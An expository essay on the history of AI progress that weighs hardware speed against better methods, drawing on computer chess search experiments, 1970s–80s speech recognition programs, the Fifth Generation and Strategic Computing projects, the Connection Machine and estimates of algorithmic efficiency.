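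A chess position usually has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 at every turn, eight half-moves lead to 35⁸ positions, more than two trillion. Nearly all programs reduce this number by a method called alpha-beta, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose one move guarantees White an advantage of three pawns. The program starts to examine a second move and finds a reply that limits White's advantage to two. It can then drop the second move, since Black's other replies could only make it worse for White. According to Regan, alpha-beta reduces the growth to a factor of about 6 for each half-move, so eight half-moves lead to about 1.7 million positions.

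The growth is still exponential. If each extra half-move takes six times as much computing, a computer a thousand times as fast can search

log(1,000) / log(6) ≈ 3.9

half-moves further, or about two more moves by each player. A millionfold speed-up, the amount Moravec wanted, buys fewer than eight half-moves.

### Lighthill's argument

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, blamed much of AI's poor record on this kind of growth, the "combinatorial explosion" in the number of ways to combine facts as a program stores more of them. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of the field, and published it in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had dashed hopes by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He found that programs succeeded only when their designers put in a lot of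 detailed knowledge about the subject, much as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued 14 years later.

Lighthill thought chess was a useful test because there are so many possible positions that a computer's speed would not necessarily decide the outcome. In 1972 the best programs played like experienced members of English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. He gave most of the credit for this modest success to the people who had devised the scoring formulas. The computer's main contribution was to look a few moves ahead quickly.

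McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce it. He also disagreed about why chess programs lost. He said it was usually because they had not examined an important line of play, and less often because they had misjudged a final position. But he too doubted that better searching would be enough. He expected a program would need to recognise the patterns players call chess ideas, and to divide a position into parts, before it could play like a master.

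The computation needed for a chess search grows exponentially with depth, but Lighthill's argument does not account for the exponential growth of computing power over time. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) points out that the two roughly cancel, so chess programs improve linearly. Searching one half-move deeper takes about six times as much computation. At Moravec's normal rate of a tenfold gain every five years, computers become six times as fast in 5 × log₁₀6, or about 3.9, years, so a program could search one half-move deeper about every four years without any new ideas. Whether this would ever produce a master depended on how much each extra half-move improved the program's play.

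### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories, tested how much searching deeper improved a chess machine's play. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a chess machine with special circuits for generating moves. Thompson played copies of Belle against each other that differed only in how deep they searched. In the first experiment, versions searching from three to eight half-moves each played 20 games against the version that searched one half-move deeper. The three-half-move version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-half-move version. In the second experiment, Condon and Thompson had six versions, searching from four to nine half-moves, each play 20 games against every other.

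*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports an average gain of 246 rating points for each extra half-move of search depth in the first experiment and 217 in the second. At those rates, a thousandfold speed-up would add 840 to 950 points, enough to lift an ordinary club player to grandmaster strength. The gains showed no sign of shrinking in the first experiment, but there was some indication in the second that they shrank at greater depths.

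But 20 games are too few to show whether the gains shrink. If one version scores 15 out of 20, its lead is most likely about 190 points, but by Heinz's method the 95 percent range runs from about 40 to 480. He estimated that detecting shrinking gains would take at least 1,000 games per match, so he had copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, play 14,650 games against each other on ordinary personal computers.

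| Depths in half-moves | Games | Lead of the deeper version | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 159 points | 30.5% |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 169 | 35.5% |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 137 | 40.4% |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 118 | 45.3% |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 112 | 48.5% |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 101 | 51.3% |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 84 | 52.4% |

The deeper version lost about a tenth of its games at almost every level, but it won less often and drew more as both versions searched further. Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that an extra half-move was worth less at the greater depths. Haworth (2002), in *Self-play*, recalculated the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had claimed. So the gains from speed shrink, as one would expect from Lighthill's argument, but they shrink gradually, and the twelfth half-move still added 84 points.

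### HiTech, Deep Thought and Deep Blue

In the first public test, the International Master David Levy bet McCarthy and others in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Northwestern University's program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½, though *Chess and Informatics* notes that he lost one game, the first a master had ever lost to a computer. Cray Blitz and Belle earned master ratings a few years later. Belle did it mainly by searching fast, without the grasp of chess ideas that McCarthy had thought a master-level program would need.

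Two projects at Carnegie Mellon University then took different approaches. Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, led the development of HiTech, which had fast special-purpose circuits but also used much more chess knowledge to judge positions. It examined about 175,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to pass a rating of 2,400. Feng-hsiung Hsu and other graduate students, working separately from Berliner, built Deep Thought, which judged positions more simply but examined about 700,000 a second. In the same year it beat Bent Larsen, the first grandmaster to lose to a machine in a regular tournament, and reached a rating of 2,552.

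By the Belle figures, quadrupling the speed adds about 170 points, which is close to Deep Thought's actual lead over HiTech. That would mean HiTech's extra knowledge added nothing, which is hard to believe. But Deep Thought's advantage did not come only from speed. It also searched more selectively, following a line further when one move was much better than all the others.

Berliner's group tested the value of knowledge more directly by removing much of HiTech's chess knowledge to make a version called LoTech. They played 1,056 games between versions of the two programs at different search depths. Searching an extra half-move ahead gained HiTech 195 points on average and LoTech 232. LoTech's larger gain would be expected if search can partly replace knowledge, since looking ahead could make up for some of what was removed. However, each match had only 16 games, so the difference could be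 due to chance.

In 1990 the two groups published opposite forecasts. Berliner and his colleagues wrote that deeper search without more knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Hsu's group predicted that a machine searching 14 or 15 half-moves ahead, and over 30 in critical lines, would reach a rating of 3,400. Murray Campbell, who worked on both machines, co-wrote both papers.

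Hsu and Campbell moved to IBM, where their team developed Deep Thought into Deep Blue. With 480 special chess processors, Deep Blue examined almost 300 times as many positions per second as Deep Thought. It lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in 1997.

If each extra half-move had still added 217 points at this depth, the extra speed would have taken Deep Blue's rating above 3,200. Regan points out that Moravec's 1998 chart put it at only 2,700 to 2,750, well below the straight line through earlier machines. He places the outcome between the two forecasts of 1990. He also rated the moves in both matches by comparing them with a later program's choices. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2,915 in the match it lost and 2,850 in the match it won, each give or take about 200. The victory is therefore poor evidence that the machine had improved since the year before.

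The match did not strictly refute Berliner either, because his forecast was about deeper search without more knowledge, and Deep Blue's team had added knowledge as well as speed. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped them, and the scoring circuits recognised thousands of features of a position. The match did show that a machine could beat the world champion while examining positions very differently from him.

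### Modern programs on old computers

Programs and computers improved together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each contributed. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019, each on the computer it used at the time. Ten times the computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and differences in power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. (The lead author is Neil Thompson, not the builder of Belle.) But a program of 2019 also benefited from sixty years of better methods, and because methods and computing power improved together, the 88 percent includes much of that benefit.

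Running a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, can separate the effects of software and hardware. Christiano, the AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of these experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He wanted both because a modern program designed for a large machine might look unfairly bad on a small one.

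In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. He gave it about 200 times as much computing on a modern machine and played it against Stockfish 13 in 1,911 games. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, from which he estimated its new rating at 2,689, a gain of 274 points. Stockfish was rated 3,630, so faster hardware had closed only 23 percent of the gap between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one.

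The reverse experiment gives hardware more credit. An earlier test had slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 with a rating of about 3,400 on a modern computer. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite its main result, that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994. Taking that level as 2,850, one can set the results side by side:

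| | 1994 computer | 2020 computer | Gain from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | about 2,690 | about 275 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,850 | about 3,400 | about 550 |
| Gain from the program | about 435 | about 710 | |

The total improvement is 985 points. Hardware accounts for 28 percent of it if the computer upgrade comes first and 56 percent if the program upgrade comes first. The ratings come from different lists and are approximate, but even exact ratings need not give a single correct percentage, because the better program also made better use of the faster machine.

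Part of the reason is probably that programmers found ways to slow the growth of the search. Modern programs examine the most promising moves to full depth and the others less deeply. They also test whether a position is so good that the player could skip a turn and still be winning, and if so, they study it little further. Regan reports that with such methods, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by less than 2. At a factor of 2, a thousandfold speed-up adds ten half-moves of depth instead of four, though these methods sometimes overlook a good move. This partly vindicates McCarthy's view that choosing which lines to examine mattered more than scoring the final positions.

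Hardware's share of the improvement also depends on the period. Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, a period in which good home computers became eight times as fast. Running the old version on the faster computer closed half the gap in strength when measured against many opponents, but only 30 percent when the two versions played each other, because self-play exaggerates the differences between versions of one program. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Hippke expected hardware's share to fall over longer periods, since each doubling of speed brings a smaller gain.

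Until about 2017, people wrote most of the scoring formulas. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says the designers' own mastery of chess came to limit these programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero overcame this limit by starting with only the rules, playing against itself, and using the results to train a neural network to judge positions. It beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish's developers then adopted a small neural network for scoring and kept their fast search. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2,747 and Stockfish 18 at 3,692, so the old program should not win even one game in 100.

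AlphaZero needed far less searching during a game because its network encoded more knowledge of chess, but training that network took thousands of specialized processors. Lighthill was right that in 1972 any intelligence in a chess program's scoring formula came from people. He reported that nobody then considered learning programs applicable to chess.

### Chess as a closed world

Chess also showed that computers could correct expert knowledge. Players believed that a king and rook defending against a king and queen had to stay close together. Ken Thompson had a computer work out every position of this ending and found that the rook could often move away from its king safely, and that the defender could hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win against Belle's perfect defence within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed, but after studying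 the ending he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. An expert system built from grandmasters' advice would have contained the mistaken rule.

Deep search can also find moves that people choose by long-term strategy. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec put together 24 test positions, half about tactics and half about the arrangement of pawns. Computers soon solved the tactical ones instantly. The position Bratko and Kopec considered hardest is about pawns. Stockfish 8 has to search it to a nominal depth of 26 half-moves before settling on the right move, which takes under 20 seconds on an eight-year-old personal computer.

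These successes depend on exact rules and a clear test of who has won, which both chess and Kalah have. The same features let AlphaZero teach itself, because a computer can play millions of games and score every one correctly. Someone planning a birthday party has no list of legal moves, cannot run the party a million times, and may not agree with the guests about whether it went well. Chess is good evidence that speed can replace human insight when a computer can generate and check the possibilities by itself, but not much evidence about problems where the hard part is working out what the possibilities are.

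McCarthy had hoped for more from chess. He liked a Soviet colleague's description of it as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly geneticists used to study heredity. But he complained that a newsletter printed computer tournament scores as if the programs were human players, without explaining why a program had missed the right move. In his 2007 introduction to AI, he compared computer chess to a science of genetics that had spent its time breeding fruit flies for races. This is a fair criticism of the contests, but people who wanted to know how much speed improved play needed those scores.

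### Harpy and Hearsay-II

Speech is less tidy than chess because speakers run words together and pronounce them differently each time. In 1972 Lighthill wrote that programs could recognise only very small vocabularies and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He thought programs that learned from different speakers were feasible only for a vocabulary something like the ten digits.

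The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had just begun a five-year programme to improve speech recognition. It wanted a program by 1976 that could understand connected sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10 percent error. The program could mishear a word as long as it got the speaker's meaning right, and the sentences could be limited to an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. The planners allowed for a computer of 100 MIPS, about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10, so they expected the task to need much more power than laboratories had.

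Carnegie Mellon entered two programs that shared a 1,011-word vocabulary for asking questions about a collection of documents. Hearsay-II divided its knowledge among modules for syllables, words, phrases and so on. Each module posted its guesses in a shared store called a blackboard, where the others could support, extend or contradict them. A scheduler decided which guess to work on next. If one word was clear, the program could start there and work outwards in both directions.

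Harpy was less flexible. Its designers combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the ways neighbouring words run together in advance, into one network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a sentence the program could accept. Harpy worked through a recording from beginning to end, comparing the sounds with the states, and at each step kept only the paths that scored nearly as well as the best one. This method, called beam search, can discard the right sentence if the beginning sounds unclear, but it keeps the number of paths manageable.

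Harpy misunderstood about 5 percent of sentences from five speakers. Hearsay-II misunderstood about 10 percent in a smaller test with one speaker and used two to three times as much computing. A rival program from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed much more varied sentences, used far more computing than either, and misunderstood over half of them.

Harpy beat Hearsay-II through a better method, not more computing power. It needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, well under the planners' allowance. Both programs had plenty of knowledge about English, but Harpy stored it in a form that a simple search could use with little computation. Even so, a 1-MIPS PDP-10 would take 28 seconds to process one second of speech, and by Moravec's figures AI researchers did not have 30 MIPS until 1994. The contest therefore supports McCarthy's view that a better method can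 make a slow machine sufficient, but only when the user is willing to wait for the answer.

### Learning from recordings

Harpy had taken its idea of a single network from Dragon, a program that James Baker had written at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states that the listener cannot observe. Each state has a certain probability of producing each kind of sound and of leading to each next state. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed the same approach. Given the sounds A, their program looked for the words W that maximised

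P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor is the probability that someone would say those words, which the group estimated by counting short sequences of words in large collections of text. The second is the probability that those words would produce those sounds, which they estimated from recordings. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so the second factor cannot distinguish them, but the first is far higher for "two" before "dogs".

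A computer set the model's thousands of probabilities from examples, as with the later programs that learned to read print. By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora could recognise 20,000 words if the speaker had first trained it and paused between words. In 1988, less than two decades after Lighthill put the limit at ten digits, Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Its training used thousands of sentences from about a hundred other people.

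Tests of Sphinx also measured how much knowledge of the language helps. When any of its 997 words could follow any other, it recognised 71 percent of spoken words correctly. With a grammar that left the equivalent of 60 equally likely choices for the next word, it recognised 94 percent, and with 20 choices, 96 percent. The sounds and the computer were the same each time. Part of Harpy's success must also have come from its narrow grammar.

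In 1991 Moravec observed that the programs that worked relatively well for seeing, hearing and moving all relied on massive numerical calculation, including statistics. Speech recognition fits his argument better than chess does, since it is a skill that evolution made easy for people. The statistical programs also improved as faster machines allowed larger models and more recordings. Speech recognition fits the knowledge principle only if knowledge includes thousands of probabilities that no expert could have supplied.

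Speech recognition is a more open problem than chess, because nobody can write down exact rules for how people talk. But turning sounds into words is only part of understanding speech. Tangora would have needed no information about who was flying to transcribe Lenat and Feigenbaum's sentence about seeing the Statue of Liberty while flying over New York.

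## The large hardware projects of the 1980s

In the early 1980s the governments of Japan and the United States each committed hundreds of millions of dollars to new technology for artificial intelligence. Both wanted computers with hundreds or thousands of processors, because single processors were improving too slowly. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the American plan from DARPA, the agency that had funded Harpy under an earlier name, projected that better circuits would make a single processor at most 20 to 30 percent faster each year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes nine to thirteen years. Moravec's tenfold gain every five years was a fall in price, and cheaper processors could make a faster machine only if many of them worked on the same problem.

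### Connecting a million small computers

Moravec had faced this difficulty in his raw-power essay, where a million dollars bought a thousand small computers and no way to use them together. A single memory that all of them shared would have been the most flexible arrangement. But it would have needed up to a million connections, and he expected it to cost far more than the processors. He therefore left each computer with its own memory and extended a design by Kenneth Batcher for a network to carry messages between them:

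1. All the computers send a message at the same moment, labelled with the numbers of the receiver and the sender and a priority.
2. A sorting circuit groups the messages by receiver and puts the most urgent in each group first.
3. The network adds a blank message for every computer at the head of its group, then swaps the contents of the blank with those of the most urgent message.
4. Another sorting circuit delivers the blanks, which now carry the urgent messages, to the receivers. The other messages return to their senders. A sender that gets a blank knows its message arrived, and one that gets its own message back can try again.

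Moravec calculated that a network for 1,024 computers would need about four chips per computer, and one for a million computers would need about 13. A message would take two microseconds to cross the smaller network and six to cross the larger. A PDP-10 executed an instruction in about a microsecond, so sending a message would have taken only about as long as two to six instructions.

He also sketched how people might program the machine. In his version of Lisp, a processor that had to calculate f(a, b, c) would give a, b and c to three free processors and wait for their answers. Each of these could divide its own work in the same way, so a search through a tree of possibilities would soon occupy the whole machine. For languages that carry out statements in order, he proposed a vertical bar to mark statements that could run together:

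A := 3 | B := 4 | C := 6 ; D := A + B + C

The last statement has to wait for the other three, and such waiting limits what extra processors can do. If a share s of a job cannot be divided, N processors can speed the job up by at most a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says that the part of a job that cannot be divided among processors limits how much faster more processors can make it. As an example of a useful test result, DARPA imagined 100 processors doing a job 50 times as fast as one. Under Amdahl's law, about 1 percent of that job cannot be divided, so a million processors would do it only 99 times as fast as one.

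The limit is less severe when the job can grow with the machine. A larger picture has more points to process at once, so the first stages of vision suit many processors well. Nobody knew whether the later stages, such as deciding what the picture shows, could be divided as easily. Moravec admitted that his software was "only partly baked". He thought simulating the machine on an ordinary computer would be almost useless, and wanted someone to build a moderate-sized version and learn from its mistakes.

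### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and planned it to last ten years. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

Its planners did not expect speed to be enough. *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stores of knowledge as the central function of future computers. This is close to the view of Feigenbaum, who publicised the project in America. The planners chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. A rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. Applying such a rule once counts as one logical inference. The planners wanted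 a machine that could make 100 million to a billion inferences per second, when existing computers made 10,000 to 100,000.

The project's engineers started with the PSI, a single-user computer designed to perform 20,000 to 30,000 inferences per second. That was about the speed of the best logic programming system on a DEC-2060, a large shared computer descended from the PDP-10. They then built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. To reach 100 million inferences per second, a machine had to be more than 3,000 times as fast as a PSI. Since using 512 processors could multiply the speed by at most 512, each processor also had to be at least six times as fast as a PSI.

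The FGCS project succeeded in building fast parallel machines. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put their speed at about 100 million inferences per second and called the results brilliant, though he noted that these might not be quite the same inferences as in the original target. He judged the project by its research plan for parallel computing, not by its vision of intelligent machines.

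The parallel machines were programmed in KL1, which *Research and development*, an account of the work at mid-project, describes as a logic language with parallel processing added. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. A KL1 program instead commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. This made it much easier to coordinate hundreds of processors, but programmers who wanted the machine to search through alternatives had to write that search themselves.

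The engineers demonstrated applications, but few outsiders adopted the machines. Customers would have had to rewrite their existing software in an unfamiliar language, while ordinary workstations could already run it and got faster every year. The robotics groups that built special computers for vision had faced the same competition.

Few programs at the time also needed so much inference. By DARPA's count, the average expert system in 1983 had about 2,000 rules. Even if checking a rule took 100 inferences, a machine making 100 million inferences per second could check all 2,000 rules 500 times a second. The project had built the machine before anyone had knowledge bases large enough to use its full speed, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would have predicted.

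### DARPA's estimates for a vehicle that sees

The American programme, Strategic Computing, began in 1983. DARPA expected it to cost $500 million to $600 million over five years and chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. For the first three years, it budgeted $159 million for general technology, $79 million for equipment and services, and $48 million for the applications. The general technology included AI programs as well as computers and chips, so these figures don't show the split between software and hardware.

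The plan gives unusually specific estimates of how much computing power AI needed. The fastest conventional computers at the time ran at 30 to 40 MIPS.

| Task | DARPA's estimate in MIPS |
|---|---|
| Recognising a pilot's spoken commands in a noisy cockpit | 40 |
| Understanding typed English with a vocabulary of 15,000 words | 1,000 |
| Recognising speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 20,000 |
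| Vision for a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Vision for the vehicle's long-range objectives | 1 million |

The last figure, a trillion operations per second, falls within the range Moravec had calculated for human vision in 1976. The plan describes it as a millionfold improvement over affordable machines, but it puts their speed at just under 100 million operations per second, which makes the improvement about ten thousandfold. A factor of a million would fit the 1-MIPS computers that, as Moravec pointed out, AI and robotics researchers went on using for decades.

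DARPA said it had scaled up the requirements from laboratory experiments. It cited a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved along a corridor, and estimated that moving at walking pace would take about a thousand times as much computing power. At 60 km/h a vehicle covers almost 17 metres per second, so the same program would have to run 15,000 times as fast. If the robot's computer provided 1 MIPS, the vehicle would need 15,000 MIPS, which is within the plan's range for it.

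An estimate of this kind gives the computing power needed to run an existing program faster. It is little help in estimating the power needed to see well, because the existing programs could not do that at any speed. The plan acknowledged that they recognised objects only in narrow settings and would need to handle shadows, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar angles. It attributed slow progress in robot vision to a lack of computing power, and slow progress in speech to both slow machines and a poor understanding of speech sounds. DARPA therefore paid for better programs as well as faster machines.

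### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle had eight wheels and a fibreglass shelter large enough for its computers and generators. It carried a colour camera and a laser scanner that measured distances up to 20 metres. The aerospace company Martin Marietta assembled it. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the system that the company's engineers prepared for a public demonstration in May 1985.

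The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) compares the vehicle's results with DARPA's schedule. The vehicle was supposed to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. It averaged 3 km/h over one kilometre in 1985, reached 10 km/h over four kilometres in 1986, and had a top speed of 20 km/h in 1987. The first road-following program used colour to classify each point of the picture as road or not road. This took little computing, but engineers had to adjust the program by hand for different roads and light.

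In August 1987 the vehicle drove across open country at 3.5 to 5 km/h, close to that year's goal of 5 km/h. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. Over about a year of trials, the vehicle completed three-quarters of its runs. It could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the engineers had chosen routes without smaller ones. It also mistook bushes it could have driven through for solid objects, because the two produced similar laser measurements. A faster computer would not have corrected this mistake.

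The National Research Council credits computing power with much of the progress. It puts the Stanford Cart's computer at half a MIPS and the vehicle's at about 100 MIPS by 1989, a 200-fold increase. Over the same period, the speed of road following rose about ten-thousandfold, which the Council says correlated with the increase in computing power. But a proportional rise would have been only 200-fold, so a factor of about 50 must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from an easier task, since a road is simpler than the cluttered rooms the Cart had crossed. Off the road, the laser helped by measuring distances directly, as Herbert's had. The Council also credits a control system influenced by Brooks, in which simple behaviours reacted to obstacles immediately while a planner worked out the route more slowly.

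Sensors also limited the vehicle's safe speed. Even a car with good brakes needs more than 30 metres to stop from 80 km/h. With a laser range of only 20 metres, the vehicle could not have avoided an unexpected obstacle at that speed, however fast its computers were.

Engineers in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with much less computing than DARPA had thought necessary for 60 km/h. By 1989 their system had 12 special computers of 10 MIPS each, or 120 MIPS, compared with the minimum of 10,000 in DARPA's plan. Each computer tracked one small patch of the picture, such as a piece of the road's edge. But the system did far less than DARPA wanted. It ignored obstacles, and shadows or puddles could confuse it.

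Dean Pomerleau's program ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. DARPA's 1983 plan had instead emphasised detailed models of objects and the use of knowledge to recognise them. By 1991 ALVINN could drive at more than 80 km/h, the speed DARPA had wanted to reach by 1990.

ALVINN also needed surprisingly little computing once it had learned. In one version, Pomerleau reduced each picture to 30 by 32 points and connected them through five intermediate units to 30 possible steering directions. That makes

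30 × 32 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950

connections. At ten pictures a second, the network performs about 50,000 multiplications per second, which a PDP-10 could have managed, though training the network and preparing the pictures took more. McCarthy could cite this as a case where people had lacked the right program and not the machine. ALVINN only followed roads, however, and people drive by recognising a great deal besides the road.

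Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that the DARPA staff and contractors who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals, methods and results. Most nevertheless believed that they had made a historic contribution to the development of computers, which is a smaller claim than the plan's promise of machines with humanlike abilities to reason, see and speak. DARPA had commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, partly because a critical account would help the agency's opponents and a favourable one would look like a whitewash.

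### The Connection Machine

DARPA also supported the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He helped found Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. In his 1985 book about the design, he argued that ordinary computers waste most of their silicon. A single processor fetches items one at a time from a large memory, so nearly all of the memory is idle at any moment. Adding memory makes the waste worse, and a program that has to search its memory slows down as it learns more. People, by contrast, can recall simple facts quickly however much they know, even though their neurons are far slower than transistors.

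Hillis wanted to put a small processor beside each small piece of memory. One processor might represent apples, another fruit and another the colour red, with connections for the relations between them. To find all the red fruits, the machine would send signals outward from "red" and "fruit" at the same time and identify the processors that received both. The time required would depend on how many links the signals had to cross, and hardly at all on how much other knowledge the machine stored. The design therefore offered Lenat and Feigenbaum's programs a way to add knowledge without making retrieval much slower, which a faster conventional processor did not.

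The first Connection Machine, in 1986, had 65,536 processors, each of which worked on one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory, for a total of 32 megabytes. The million frames of common sense that Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to enter would have taken about 30 times as much memory. At any moment, each processor either carried out a shared instruction or did nothing. This suited pictures, where the machine could apply one operation to every point, but not programs whose parts do different things. Tärnlund thought this design made the machine more specialised than the Japanese ones, and that its network was harder to enlarge and too slow. Moravec's disappointing sabbatical with a Connection Machine supports the complaint about communication.

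Many customers used the machines for scientific calculations, such as simulating fluid flow, which have a regular structure and well-known equations. In 1991 the company switched to standard workstation processors that could each follow their own instructions. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

David Waltz, an AI researcher who had joined Thinking Machines, used the hardware to store many examples instead of a network of concepts. In 1986 he and Craig Stanfill proposed that a computer could compare a new case with all the stored examples at once and copy the answer from the most similar ones. In a 1988 article in the journal *Daedalus* on the prospects for building truly intelligent machines, Waltz argued that AI had relied too heavily on search and hand-written rules, and that massively parallel computers made this sort of memory a practical alternative. He did not think hardware would be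 enough, because an intelligent machine would also have to learn from experience.

Waltz and several colleagues later tested the method on the US census, in which people described their jobs in their own words and the Census Bureau sorted the answers into hundreds of categories. An expert system for this task had taken 192 person-months to build. The Connection Machine program took four, and it could classify a larger share of the answers to the required accuracy. Computing power had replaced most of the labour of writing rules, but the program still depended on human knowledge because its stored examples were answers that clerks had already classified. Few problems in AI came with so many worked examples.

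### Measured against a brain

The table compares the machines with Moravec's 1988 estimate of ten trillion operations per second for a human brain. It uses the Japanese planners' conversion of one logical inference to 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, and a speed of about a billion additions per second for the first Connection Machine.

| Machine | Operations per second | Shortfall from the brain estimate |
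|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1989 | 100 million | 100,000 times |
| First Connection Machine, 1986 | About 1 billion | 10,000 times |
| Fifth Generation prototype, 1992 | 10 to 100 billion | 100 to 1,000 times |

By this measure the first Connection Machine had roughly the power of one retina. Moravec's 1998 estimate would make each shortfall ten times larger. Nobody in the 1980s had a machine with the power of a brain, so the disappointments of the decade cannot refute the claim that such a machine would be enough for intelligence.

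The large hardware projects of the 1980s bear on the claim that computing power sets the pace of AI. In Japan, inference became several thousand times faster in ten years, but what programs could work out did not improve comparably. Moravec could answer that he had never thought reasoning lacked computing power, and that the vehicles, which depended on vision, did improve. Parallel machines were also an unfair test of speed, because their users had to spend years inventing languages and programs for them.

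The projects met their hardware goals more often than their goals for intelligence. The Connection Machine had far more than the 1,000 processors DARPA had asked for, and the Japanese machines reached their target speed. But the projects did not meet every hardware goal. DARPA had also wanted a signal processor capable of a trillion operations per second by the end of the 1980s, and no general-purpose supercomputer ran that fast until late 1996. Part of the difference lies in how the planners wrote the goals. Engineers can reach 100 million inferences per second by adding processors, but no number of processors is certain to produce a program that understands what is happening in front of a vehicle.

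## Measuring how much progress came from hardware and how much from software

Moravec and McCarthy had no common unit for comparing computing power with ideas. Later researchers found one by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much computing different methods need to reach it. The less computing a method needs, the higher its algorithmic efficiency. A new method that gets the same result with a quarter of the arithmetic is four times as efficient as the old one.

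Effective computing is the physical amount of computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a laboratory's training run in 2025 uses ten times as many operations as its run in 2020, and its methods now need only a quarter of the operations for any given result. Its effective computing has grown by a factor of

10 × 4 = 40

With the methods of 2020, the laboratory would have needed 40 times the original number of operations to match the new program. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. The larger run contributed log 10 / log 40, or 62 percent, of the growth, and the better methods contributed 38 percent.

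### Grace's six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) was the first broad attempt to measure how much progress came from hardware and how much from software. Katja Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know how quickly a thinking program might improve. She estimated software progress in a field by subtracting the rough contribution of faster computers from the total improvement. The gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

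Grace studied logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as staff rosters, and machine learning. Programs that play Go had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and faster hardware could explain about half of that. The split between hardware and software was harder to see in other fields. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for 20 years while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from faster hardware.

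Competitions that run every program on the same machines measure software alone. In competitions for logic programs, performance rose only 5 to 15 percent a year. Programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem, roughly doubled in speed every year. But Grace warned that people had drawn attention to this problem because the programs for it had improved so much. She also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than other qualities people care about. Her estimates therefore probably overstate software progress.

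Most of the improvements were small and added up smoothly over the years, as Moravec had expected. But people could already state and score these problems exactly. McCarthy was more concerned with problems that nobody knew how to state, and the study offers little evidence about those.

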